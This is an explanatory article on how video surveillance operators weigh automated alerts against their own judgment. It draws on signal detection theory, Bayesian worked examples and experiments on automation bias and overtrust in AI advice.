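# How Surveillance Operators Respond When an Automated Video Alert Conflicts with Their Own Judgment

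## The monitoring task and the four ways to answer an alert

Video surveillance operators watch live footage of streets, stations, shops and other sites, and decide when something calls for a response, such as a radio message to a guard or the police. Many now work with software that analyzes the same footage and flags moments that may matter, such as a person climbing a fence or a bag alone on a platform. Such software is an automated analyst, which reports whether something of concern is present but leaves the decision to the operator. Operators and software both make mistakes, so they will sometimes disagree, and the operator then has to choose between the software's report and their own reading of the footage.

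Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined this kind of choice since at least the 1990s, though rarely with real surveillance video. In most of their experiments, people look for targets in other material, such as X-ray images of baggage, drone and satellite pictures, sonar or faces. The findings apply only partly to surveillance video, because a camera feed runs continuously and doesn't require a response, whereas a baggage image stays still until someone answers yes or no.

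### The job

Nobody can watch every camera in a modern control room. Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler (2013), in *Looking for trouble*, cite a survey of 11 local authority and private security control rooms in which each operator had between 27 and 520 cameras to cover, with up to 175 feeds on display at once. They also cite an older experiment with prison cameras in which people detected 83% of suspicious events when they watched four monitors and 84% with nine, but only 64% with sixteen. The review *Human Factors of CCTV* reports that most of the literature also puts the maximum at sixteen, although the workable number depends on how complex the task is.

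Operators have more cameras than they can watch, so they choose among them. Stainer and colleagues tracked the eye movements of two police operators in Dundee during live morning, afternoon and night shifts, for 15 minutes each time. The room had about 100 cameras and a wall of 47 monitors, yet both operators spent more than 90% of their time looking at a single desk screen, the spot monitor, where they called up one camera after another. They seem to have picked cameras where they expected trouble, watching nightclubs closely at night and hardly at all in mid-morning. Piza and Moton (2023), in *Proactive monitoring and operator discretion*, also observed control rooms and concluded that organisational culture, the operator's own characteristics and the use of the land under the cameras may all affect who and what operators watch. Stainer and colleagues' sample of two people and ninety minutes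 of recording is too small to represent the profession, but any operator who watches one feed at a time has little or no view of the rest.

The events that operators look for are also rare, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?* (Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer, 2014) describes a simulated luggage-screening task in which people missed 7% of targets when one in two bags held a target, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

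The evidence that long watches cause errors is mixed. *See no evil*, a review of the surveillance operator's task, lists long shifts, information overload and distraction among the difficulties found through interviews and observations in control rooms. But in *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, 42 full-time operators watched a 90-minute video for four kinds of target behaviour and, as a group, showed no vigilance decrement, meaning no fall in detection as the watch went on.

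### What people miss without help

Näsholm and colleagues measured how much people overlook on one clear screen without software to help them. Of their 171 participants, 84 were infantry soldiers who had monitored security cameras as part of their duties for an average of five years. The other 87 were students and university staff with no such experience. Each person watched one clip of an alleyway and described aloud anything suspicious, as if to a colleague on the ground.

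In the last minute of the clip, a group of people met, pushed one another about and appeared to make a drug deal, while one of them stole a bicycle. Meanwhile, a woman walked into the back of the scene and stayed in view for nine seconds. For about half the participants, she put a suspicious parcel on the ground, looked straight into the camera and left. For the rest, she wore a pirate costume with a parrot on her shoulder. She was not hard to see, since all twenty people in a pilot test spotted her after the researchers told them to look out for her. The researchers also varied the clip's length, which was either just under 2 minutes or just under 43. Most of the extra time showed an almost empty alley.

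When questioned afterwards, 66% of the participants failed to report her correctly (55% for the parcel and 79% for the pirate). Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view while attention is on something else. While 61% of the soldiers and 50% of the novices missed the parcel, the researchers found no significant effect of experience or clip length.

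Some of these people had noticed somebody but could not say what they had seen; one remembered a man with a saxophone. When the researchers counted any mention of a figure in the background, the share who missed the woman with the parcel fell to 24%. In the running commentary, only 30% of the people who had the parcel in their clip described it correctly. The commentary is closer to the operator's job, because a colleague on the ground can act only on what the operator reports at the time.

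These figures apply when one incident already holds the operator's attention and a second begins behind it, so they are not a general miss rate for surveillance. Still, Näsholm and colleagues point out that real control rooms have more screens and often poorer images, which should make misses more common. The result also means that an operator who sees no parcel where the software reports one may have missed it while looking at the right screen.

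### Two ways to be wrong and two ways to disagree

Software can help with this weakness. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014) explain in *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* that an alarm system relieves people of continuous monitoring and draws their attention when something needs it. The person still chooses how to respond. But no such system is free of error, a point that Dadashi, Stedmon and Pridmore make about automatic surveillance in *Semi-automated CCTV surveillance*. The trade magazine SDM gives examples from older motion-based software, which raised alarms over shadows, insects, headlights and moving plants, and operators had to review each alarm.

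The automated analyst has two outputs. An alert means "something is there", and silence, usually the absence of any message, means "nothing is there". Signal detection theory, the standard account of how observers distinguish signals from noise, compares these outputs with the true state of the scene.

| Software's output | Something of concern is present | Nothing of concern is present |
|---|---|---|
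| Alert | Hit | False alarm |
| Silence | Miss | Correct silence |

Lowering the threshold at which the software raises an alert reduces missed events but produces more false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. According to Onnasch and colleagues, designers tend to set the threshold very low because a missed event is usually worse than a false alarm in safety work. Operators can therefore expect many false alarms.

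When deciding, though, the operator does not know which column of that table applies. The operator has only the software's output and perhaps their own reading of the footage. A second table compares the two.

| Software's output | Operator sees a threat | Operator sees no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Both find a threat | Conflict on an alert |
| Silence | Conflict on silence | Both find nothing |

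When the software raises an alert and the operator disagrees, the alert may be false or the operator may have overlooked something, such as a parcel. When the operator suspects a threat but the software raises no alert, the software may have missed a real event or the operator may have mistaken an innocent one for a threat. Even when they agree, both can miss the same thing.

### Four answers

An operator can agree with the software's output, disagree with it, delegate the decision to it, or ask for more information. Operators who agree judge the footage and then decide as the output indicates, which in a conflict means giving up their own judgment. Those who disagree judge the footage and decide against the output. Those who delegate accept the output as the decision without judging the case themselves. Those who ask for more information postpone the decision to look at further evidence,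 a step researchers often call cross-checking.

In a hypothetical case, a man on a station platform picks up a bag and walks towards the exit, and theft-detection software raises an alert. The operator saw the same man put the bag down two minutes earlier and believes it is his, so her judgment conflicts with the alert. If she agrees with the software, she sets aside what she saw and sends staff to stop him. If she disagrees, she dismisses the alert and lets him leave. If she wants more information, she rewinds the recording to check that it was the same man, or asks a guard to go and look. If she had delegated, she would have passed the alert to the guards without opening the clip, and there would have been no conflict because she would not have formed her own judgment.

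Now suppose that the software raises no alert. The operator has the platform on her spot monitor and sees a man glance around and pick up a bag that a woman has left beside a bench. If she agrees with the software, she reasons that it would have flagged a real theft, and she lets him go. If she disagrees, she radios the guards on her own judgment. She can also look for more evidence by switching to a second camera or rewinding the footage to see who the woman was. If she had delegated the monitoring to the software, she would have opened only the cameras that raised alerts, so she would not have seen the man take the bag or known that there was anything to decide.

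An alert prompts operators to judge whether it is correct, but nothing prompts that judgment when the system is silent. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) note in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* that people often accept silence tacitly, without treating it as information that could be wrong. With a hundred cameras and one spot monitor, operators have little choice but to delegate to the system when it is silent.

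### Compliance, reliance on silence and trust

The usual names for these responses come from research on warning systems. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance, which is acting as an alert suggests, from reliance on silence, which is taking no action because no alert has come. Human-factors papers mostly call the second "reliance", which can also mean letting the software's output influence a decision in any way. Each can result from two of the four answers. For example, the operator who sends guards after the man with the bag complies whether she watched the clip and deferred to the alert or never opened the clip.

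The two are kept apart because a person can do a lot of one and little of the other. An operator may respond quickly to every alert and still scan the cameras without alerts, having learned that the software misses things. Another may ignore most alerts as nuisances but assume that nothing is wrong on a camera without one. Whether either habit is sensible depends on the predictive value of the output, which is the share of alerts, or of silences, that turn out to be correct.

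*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, defines two errors that result when the software is wrong and the operator goes along with it. In an omission error, people fail to notice a problem because the software failed to detect it. The software's miss is followed by the operator's reliance on its silence. In a commission error, people follow a wrong directive or warning without checking it, or despite evidence against it. When the warning is an alert, this means complying with a false alarm. Skitka had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft and respond to 100 events, half of the students with a monitoring aid and half without. On six events the aid gave no prompt, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 for those without it. On six others the aid gave a wrong instruction, which students followed 3.92 times on average, although they knew that the aid could fail and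 that their other instruments were always accurate. Students with the aid still gave more correct responses overall, 88.7 against 83.7. People also miss things unaided, so a comparison with an unaided group is needed to show how many omissions come from the software. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* makes this comparison for medication orders and found that participants failed to detect 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software gave no alert than when they had no software.

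Unlike compliance and reliance on silence, which an observer can count, trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate statements about the system. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine. Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance without fully determining it, since workload, self-confidence and lack of time also affect what people do. Drnec and colleagues cite people who reported high trust in an automatic system but chose to work by hand, and others who reported low trust but used a poor system anyway, particularly when they were busy.

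*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) reports all three measures. Certified airport screeners and students searched X-ray images for guns and knives. Some of them used an aid that always signalled when a weapon was present, but also gave false alarms and sometimes marked the wrong object. The screeners reported a target after 76% of the aid's alerts and the students after 58%. When the aid indicated no target, the screeners passed the bag 96% of the time and the students 88%. Their trust ratings, 4.27 and 3.95 on a seven-point scale, did not differ significantly, so the ratings alone would not have revealed the clear difference in behaviour. The groups were small, with 12 screeners and 15 students in the comparison of behaviour.

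The behavioural figures also have a weakness, because a screener who would have found the gun unaided still counts as complying with the alert. The screeners were much better than the students at finding weapons in a test without the aid, so some of their higher "compliance" may only mean that they and the software had both found the gun. To tell compliance from agreement, researchers need to record the person's own judgment before the software gives its output. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), an experiment on intrusion alerts for drones, logs each operator's decision before and after the advice and measures trust separately by questionnaire. Its log therefore shows when an operator switches from a correct answer to a wrong one. Operators in a working control room give no answer before the alert, so a log of their responses cannot show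 by itself how often they changed their minds.

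## Working out what an alert is worth

Whether an operator should follow an alert depends on how likely a real incident is and how bad each possible mistake would be. A hypothetical control room can show how to work out both, and the answers give a standard for judging real operators' decisions.

Suppose the software checks 1,000 short clips, of which 20 show a real incident. It raises an alert on 90% of the clips with incidents and 5% of the others. That makes 18 correct alerts (90% of 20) and 49 false alarms (5% of 980), or 67 alerts in all. Only 27% of the alerts are correct, although the software classifies about 95% of the clips correctly. The other 933 clips draw no alert. Two of them contain an incident, so the software is correct on 99.8% of the clips it doesn't flag.

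Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same figure without counting clips:

P(incident given alert) = (0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.067 = 27%

The top line is the chance that a clip contains an incident and draws an alert. The bottom line adds the chance of a false alarm, which is larger because innocent clips are much more common. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2015) describes an imaginary air-cargo scanner with the same 90% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate. The share of correct alarms drops to 15% because only one item in a hundred holds a threat. Cazares points out that developers look at the 90% and the 5%, while operators experience the 15%, so a system that tests well can seem poor to them. The true rates differ from site to site, and operators may not know the rates at theirs.

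### Adding the operator's own reading

Now suppose an operator watches every clip and judges it before she sees the software's output. She recognises 80% of real incidents and wrongly suspects 10% of innocent clips. Assume for now that her errors are independent of the software's, meaning she is no more likely to miss an incident if the software missed it, or to suspect an innocent clip if the software flagged it.

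In a conflict on an alert, the software flags a clip and she sees nothing. She overlooks 20% of the 18 incidents that drew an alert, which is 3.6 clips, and correctly sees nothing in 90% of the 49 false alarms, which is 44.1 clips. (Fractional clip counts are averages over many batches of 1,000.) The chance of a real incident is therefore 3.6 / 47.7, or 7.5%. In a conflict on silence, she suspects a clip that the software did not flag. She catches 1.6 of the 2 incidents that the software missed and wrongly suspects 93.1 of the 931 innocent clips without an alert, so the chance of a real incident is 1.6 / 94.7, or 1.7%.

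| Software's output | Operator's own reading | Clips | Real incidents | Chance of a real incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Threat | 19.3 | 14.4 | 75% |
| Alert | No threat | 47.7 | 3.6 | 7.5% |
| Silence | Threat | 94.7 | 1.6 | 1.7% |
| Silence | No threat | 838.3 | 0.4 | 0.05% |

The calculation is quicker with odds. Before any evidence, the odds of an incident are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how often that evidence appears with an incident divided by how often it appears without one. An alert has a ratio of 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, and the operator's failure to see anything has a ratio of 0.20 / 0.90 = 0.22. Together they give odds of 18 × 0.22 / 49 = 0.082, which is a probability of 7.5%. When the operator suspects an incident but the system gives no alert, her suspicion multiplies the odds by 8 and the lack of an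 alert divides them by 9.5. The clip is therefore slightly less likely to contain an incident than one picked at random.

### When both fail on the same clips

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the errors are independent. The operator and the software watch the same footage, so bad light or a blocked view can cause both to make mistakes. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, expect this overlap to be common in practice. There is some evidence of it from another task, detecting synthetic legal evidence. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compares people with four AI models on 999 images, using a correlation that would be 0 if their successes were unrelated and 1 if they were right and wrong on the same images. The correlation was 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model, and 0.66 to 0.84 between one model and another,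 so a second AI model would have been a less independent check on an AI model than a person would.

Agreement is worth much less when the operator and the software tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the error rates in the example stay the same, but the operator misses both of the incidents that the software misses and wrongly suspects half of the software's false alarms. When both find a threat, the chance of a real incident falls from 75% to 40%. When both find nothing, the chance that they have missed an incident rises about fivefold, though only to 0.2%. If the operator suspects something that the software did not flag, it is never a real incident, because the software has already flagged every incident the operator can catch.

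When the operator disagrees with an alert, the chance that the alert is correct happens to stay at 7.5%, because the effects of overlapping misses and overlapping false alarms cancel out. If only the misses overlapped, the chance would fall to 4.3%, and if only the false alarms did, it would rise to 12.8%. Estimating this chance therefore requires knowing which errors the operator and the software share, not just that their errors are correlated.

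People who overlook the evidence they share with an AI system will put too much faith in agreement between the two. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call this correlation neglect in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their example, a disease affects one person in a thousand. A positive finding from either a doctor or an AI system alone means only a 6.5% chance of disease, but positive findings from both mean an 83.1% chance if the two are independent. If both used the same X-ray, the second finding would add much less. In their mathematical model, a person who counts shared evidence twice can make worse decisions with an informative AI system than without one.

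### The threshold for acting

A probability doesn't settle what to do until the operator compares the costs of being wrong. Let p be the chance of a real incident, C_FA the cost of a needless dispatch and C_miss the cost of failing to respond to a real incident. Each is the extra cost of the mistake compared with the right decision in the same situation. If the operator acts, her expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA. If she doesn't, it is p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

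(1 − p) × C_FA < p × C_miss, which means p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless dispatch, the operator should send someone whenever the chance of an incident is above 1 / 51, or about 2%. When the system raises an alert but she sees nothing wrong, the chance is 7.5%, so she should send someone. She should not send anyone when she suspects a threat but the system has raised no alert, because the chance is then 1.7%.

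The advice for when an operator disagrees with an alert is fairly robust, since it holds as long as a miss is more than about 12 times as bad as a needless dispatch. The advice for when an operator disagrees with the system's silence is much less robust, since it reverses if a miss is more than 58 times as bad, or if 25 clips in 1,000 contain an incident instead of 20.

The formula can't supply the cost ratio. *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory* (Scurich, John and Burns, 2022) calls the acceptable trade-off between the two errors "an inherently subjective value judgment". Professionals who make such decisions may also use a much higher threshold than the formula gives. Doctors can use the same formula to decide when to treat a patient without a firm diagnosis. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues,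 2023) reviewed attempts to apply it to tuberculosis. The calculated threshold was around 2–3%, but most physicians said they would not treat below 20–50%. One possible reason is that they considered harm from unnecessary treatment worse than the same harm from untreated disease.

An operator with a threshold of 20% would dismiss every alert in the example that she disagreed with, and this need not be a mistake. If she acted on those alerts, she would send guards to about 12 innocent scenes for every real incident she caught. If the guards stop and search someone each time, a cost of 1 may be too low.

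### The price of a second look

The operator can often cross-check before deciding. Suppose a second look carries a loss of 0.1, including the delay, which is a tenth of the loss from a needless dispatch. It reveals 95% of real incidents and wrongly suggests an incident in 5% of innocent cases, and its errors are independent of the earlier ones. The operator then does whatever the second look indicates.

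When the system raises an alert and the operator disagrees, dispatching at once has an expected loss of 0.925, counting each needless dispatch as 1, because 92.5% of these dispatches are needless. The expected loss of taking a second look combines the losses from the look itself, the incidents still missed and the needless dispatches still made.

0.1 + (0.075 × 0.05 × 50) + (0.925 × 0.05 × 1) = 0.335

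In a conflict on silence, doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.017 × 50, or 0.845 before rounding, compared with 0.191 for taking a second look. A second look is therefore by far the best response to either kind of conflict, unless the look itself adds a loss of more than 0.69 in a conflict on an alert or 0.75 in a conflict on silence. Sending a guard across the site may add that much. A quick look can also be worth less than these figures suggest, because an operator who rewinds the same blurred footage is likely to repeat the same error.

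When the operator and the software agree, a second look isn't worth taking, however small its penalty. If both find a threat, a reassuring look lowers the chance of an incident only from 75% to 13%, still far above the 2% threshold. If both find nothing, an alarming look raises it from 0.05% to 0.9%, still below the threshold. In medicine, *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* states that a test makes sense only if its result may change the decision. De Rooij and colleagues explain that the option of testing replaces the single threshold with two, one between doing nothing and testing and another between testing and treating. If looking carries a penalty of 0.1, the operator should do nothing when the chance of an incident is below about 0.3%, look when it is between 0.3% and 25%, and act at once when it is higher.

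Cazares recommends a similar arrangement for the imaginary cargo scanner, in which a more accurate and more expensive scanner checks the items that set off the first one. This raises the share of correct alarms from 15% to 78%, but the pair catches 88 threats in 100, compared with 90 for the first scanner alone.

### When delegation is cheapest

If the operator can't take a second look, her best decision in all four rows of the table is to act when the software alerts and do nothing when it doesn't. Her own reading never changes the decision, so she could delegate to the software and get the same result with less work. Delegating costs 149 per 1,000 clips, from 49 needless dispatches at 1 each and two misses at 50 each. Working without the software, she would make 98 needless dispatches and miss four incidents, at a cost of 298.

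A second look changes this, because she can use her own reading to choose which clips to check again. If she reads all 67 clips with alerts and takes a second look at every conflict, the total loss from errors and second looks on those clips falls from 49 to 21, or by 0.42 per clip read. Doing the same with the 933 clips without alerts lowers the loss from 100 to 38, but that is only 0.07 per clip because she has to read so many more.

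The best policy therefore depends on how much of a burden it is for her to read a clip. If the burden is below 0.07, she should read every clip. Between 0.07 and 0.42, she should read the clips with alerts and delegate the rest. Above 0.42, she should delegate all of them. In a busy control room, opening only the cameras with alerts may well be the best policy, even though it may look complacent.

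The case for delegating a decision to an AI system is stronger when its errors overlap with the person's. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) proves that when people treat overlapping evidence as independent, more overlap lowers how capable an AI system must be to outperform, on its own, the person and the system together.

### Sensitivity and the response criterion

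So far the operator has either seen a threat or not, but real footage is often somewhere in between. Signal detection theory deals with this by separating two things. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well someone can tell real incidents from innocent scenes. The response criterion is the amount of evidence they require before they call something a threat. The formula for sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

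where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means pure guessing. The software in the example has a d′ of 2.9 and the operator 2.1. Lowering her criterion, like lowering the software's threshold, trades misses for false alarms but leaves her d′ the same.

An alert doesn't make the footage any clearer, but it should change how much evidence she requires. According to the formula that Meyer and Kuchar use, she should act when the likelihood ratio of what she sees is above

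β = (C_FA / C_miss) × (1 − p) / p,

where p is now the chance of an incident given the software's output alone. After an alert, β is (1/50) × (49/18), or 0.054. She should send someone unless what she sees is at least 18 times as likely in an innocent scene as in a real incident, and her ordinary "no threat" is only 4.5 times as likely. After silence, β is 9.3, and her ordinary suspicion, with a ratio of 8, falls just short. A clear view of a man cutting a bicycle lock would easily pass. So the earlier advice to follow the software in both conflicts applies to an average reading, and a very clear view should override it.

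Even with the best possible criteria, a second opinion may add little. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that a person and an aid that each have a d′ of 1 can reach about 1.3 together if their errors are independent. If the person has a d′ of 1 and the aid has a d′ of 2, they can reach only 2.06, hardly better than the aid alone.

### How people weigh an aid in practice

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested how close people come to this standard. They had 80 students in Tel Aviv act as factory inspectors. The students saw pictures of vertical bars and had to pick out the faulty products, whose bars came from a distribution with a different average length. Half of the products were faulty, and students gained ten points for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one.

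The students first worked alone and reached an average d′ of 1.79. They then did 200 trials with an aid that showed a red cue for "sort out" or a green one for "pass". Half of them had an aid that was better than they were (d′ of 2.6, 90% of cues correct), and the other half had one that was worse (d′ of 1.05, 70% correct). Everyone got feedback after each answer during training, but only half of each group kept getting it in the main trials.

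Wiczorek and Meyer measured how far each person's criterion shifted after a red or green cue, compared with when they worked alone. They used the shift after a red cue to measure compliance and the shift after a green cue to measure reliance on silence, although the green cue was a visible message. They don't give the best possible shifts, but these can be calculated from the design. With equal payoffs and as many faulty products as sound ones, the best shift is the natural logarithm of the odds that the cue is correct, divided by the person's own d′. This is ln(0.9/0.1) / 1.79 = 1.23 for the better aid and 0.47 for the poorer one.

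| Aid | Feedback | Shift after red cue | Shift after green cue | Best shift | Joint d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better (d′ 2.6) | No | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.23 | 2.0 |
| Better (d′ 2.6) | Yes | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.23 | 2.5 |
| Poorer (d′ 1.05) | No | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.47 | 1.6 |
| Poorer (d′ 1.05) | Yes | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 1.6 |

Without feedback, people gave the better aid roughly half to two-thirds of the weight it deserved. Their joint d′ was not significantly higher than when they worked alone, and they would have scored higher by copying the aid every time. Feedback brought their shifts close to the best values and raised their joint d′ to 2.5, still slightly below the aid's own 2.6.

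The results for the poorer aid are harder to interpret. Joint d′ fell to 1.6 with or without feedback, significantly below what the students had managed alone, and Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that the students should have ignored the aid. But if its errors were independent of theirs, it could have raised their d′ to nearly 2.0, and their average shifts were fairly close to the size needed for that. Giving the aid too much weight therefore can't fully explain the drop. The students may have judged the bars less carefully once they had help, or followed the cues inconsistently. Or some may have followed the aid far too much while others ignored it, which the averages would not show.

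Self-confidence did not explain who used the aid either, as those with more confidence in themselves did not use it any less. Students rated their confidence in their own work at 3.5 out of 5 and their trust in the better aid at 3.4, although the aid was clearly more accurate than they were. Those who trusted the aid more shifted further after green cues, but not after red ones. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat the aid as a teammate, so they take some advice even from a poor aid and still want to contribute when the aid is good, but the experiment did not test this.

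Feedback doesn't always work as well as it did with the better aid. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) ran three experiments, each with about 40 adults, who judged whether images of random dots were mainly orange or mainly blue. The researchers told them that their aid was right 93% of the time and showed them after every trial whether their own answer was correct. The aid improved their performance, but their criteria moved only about half as far as they should have, and on average they would have done better by copying the aid. Both studies used still images in which targets were common, so their figures may not carry over to surveillance video, where incidents are rare. Many workplaces also give less feedback than these laboratories did. Wiczorek and Meyer note that people there often get only a summary at the end, not a verdict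 on each decision.

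## Agreeing or disagreeing: does it matter whether the software says "threat" or "clear"?

In Wiczorek and Meyer's factory task, students who got feedback gave red and green cues about equal weight. But both kinds of mistake carried the same penalty, and half of the products were faulty. Neither is true of surveillance, so operators might defer to the software more readily when it says "threat" than when it says "clear", or the reverse.

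Most of the evidence comes from simulated drone strikes, aircraft identification, lie detection and face matching. In these tasks the "clear" verdict is a visible message, such as "ally" or "truthful", so the results may not hold for an operator who gets no message.

### Recording the first judgment

As with the airport screeners, counting how often operators follow an alert doesn't separate the times they gave way to the software from the times they already agreed with it. Suppose an operator reports a threat after 76 of 100 alerts. If she had already seen a threat in 70 of the 100 cases, she gave way in 6 of the 30 conflicts, or 20%. If she had seen one in only 20 cases, she gave way in 56 of the 80 conflicts, or 70%.

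Judge-then-advise experiments avoid this problem. The participant records an answer, often with a confidence rating, then sees the software's verdict and either keeps the answer or changes it. Researchers can count how often people change their answer when the verdict differs from it, separately for those who first reported a threat and those who first reported none. Trials where the verdict matches the first answer serve as a check, because any changes there must have another cause, such as second thoughts.

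The design has drawbacks. People who have already given an answer may defend it, and routinely asking them to reconsider may prompt changes that a working operator would never make. In a control room, the alert also usually comes first and draws the operator's eyes to the scene.

### Giving way to random advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, used this design to simulate drone strikes. On each of 12 trials, participants saw eight greyscale images for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with an ally symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile, after a reminder that mistakes could kill children. Participants never learned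 whether any answer was right, so they could not change their later answers because they had seen the robot make errors.

When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment (135 people) and 67.3% in the second (423 people online). When it agreed, they reversed it in only 1.2% and 2.2% of cases, so the disagreement caused nearly all of the reversals. Because of these reversals, accuracy fell from 72.1% on first answers to 53.8% after the robot disagreed in the first experiment, and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second.

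People still used some judgment when the robot disagreed with them. They reversed wrong answers more often than right ones, and those who kept their answers had been more confident at the start (66 out of 100 against 49 in the first experiment). The robot's form made little difference. A life-sized humanoid had no more influence than its projected image, and when a machine showed its verdict in a text box, as surveillance software might, people still reversed their answers in 65.1% of disagreements.

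Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, because the advice was worthless and the robot had told people that it could be wrong. But participants had little chance of finding out how bad the advice was. The robot disagreed with them on six trials in 12, and even an independent aid that is right 90% of the time would disagree on about four with a person who is right 72% of the time. In the second experiment, people rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, and anyone who believed the robot was better had a reason to switch to its answer.

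People also gave way more readily to a "clear" verdict than to a "threat" verdict. They reversed their answer more often when they had first said "enemy" than when they had first said "ally". The main text gives regression coefficients for this difference but no percentages for each group. If the coefficients are log odds, as is usual for a yes-or-no outcome, the odds of a reversal were about 1.6 times as high after "enemy" in both experiments, a gap of roughly ten percentage points. For the decision to fire, the odds of a reversal were more than twice as high. Some of that larger gap may come from people who still thought they were looking at an enemy but didn't want to shoot.

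### Advice that people can check

People changed their answers much less often in an aircraft-identification task in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public aged 25 or younger who had attended university. The public sample came from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023).

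Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some of the features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described the source as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training.

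| Advice | Cadets who switched | Public who switched |
|---|---|---|
| From an AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| From a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Source extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Source still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets paid attention to how well tested the source was, but whether it was an AI or a person made no significant difference to them. Neither factor made a significant difference to the young members of the public. In the full survey of 9,000, people switched most often for a well-tested human analyst, but when the source was still being tested, they switched more often for the AI than for the human.

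These rates include rounds in which the advice matched the first answer. Random advice contradicts half of all first answers, whatever the person's skill, so the rates in conflicts alone could be up to twice as high, or about 13% for cadets and 23% for the public. The paper's summary tables list higher overall switching rates, 14% and 23%, without explaining the difference. Even if those are correct, cadets switched in at most 28% of conflicts and the public in at most 46%, well below the rates in the drone-strike experiments.

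Kahn and colleagues also looked at whether the advice was right, using only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could check the answer themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%. About half of the advice was wrong, so wrong advice misled cadets about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. The cadets had been more accurate in practice (77% against the public's 52%, which is barely better than guessing), but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this. They suggest that military training may explain the gap, but they can't prove it. The cadets also took part three years later than the public, when AI tools were more familiar.

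Their other finding, that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, is less useful. The analysis covers about as many rounds as there were easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include those in which the AI only confirmed the person's first answer. If it does, someone who was right and kept their answer when the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice.

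The results can't show whether it mattered if the advice was "friendly" or "enemy". The advice was chosen at random, but the main text doesn't give separate switching rates for the two. The figures for right and wrong advice don't show this either, because wrong advice could be "friendly" or "enemy".

### When the verdict accuses someone

An alert about a person's behaviour is a kind of accusation, and people may resist it for that reason. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, using written statements about car accidents, operations and missed deadlines at work. Half of the statements contained lies. The 373 participants saw each statement with a verdict from a fictitious AI model, shown on a slider from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and gave their own judgment on an identical slider. The model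 was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% of the time for others.

When the model's verdict was "deceptive", people's answers were on average 19.4 points closer to "truthful" than the model's score. When its verdict was "truthful", their answers were only 5.3 points closer to "deceptive". The model's scores averaged about 25 points either side of zero, so people's answers averaged roughly 6 points on the deceptive side after a "deceptive" verdict and 20 points on the truthful side after a "truthful" one.

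| Model's accuracy | Model's verdict | Distance from model's score | Approximate average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | Deceptive | 21.8 towards "truthful" | −3 |
| 54% | Truthful | 7.8 towards "deceptive" | +17 |
| 89% | Deceptive | 17.0 towards "truthful" | −8 |
| 89% | Truthful | 2.7 towards "deceptive" | +22 |

After an accusation, the average answer was only just on the "deceptive" side. But participants did not judge the statements before seeing the model's advice, so nobody knows what they would have answered without it. They may have resisted accusations, or they may have believed most of what they read. The figures fit the second explanation well. With either model, the midpoint of the two average answers is about +7 rather than zero, as it would be if people had added the same small amount of belief to every statement.

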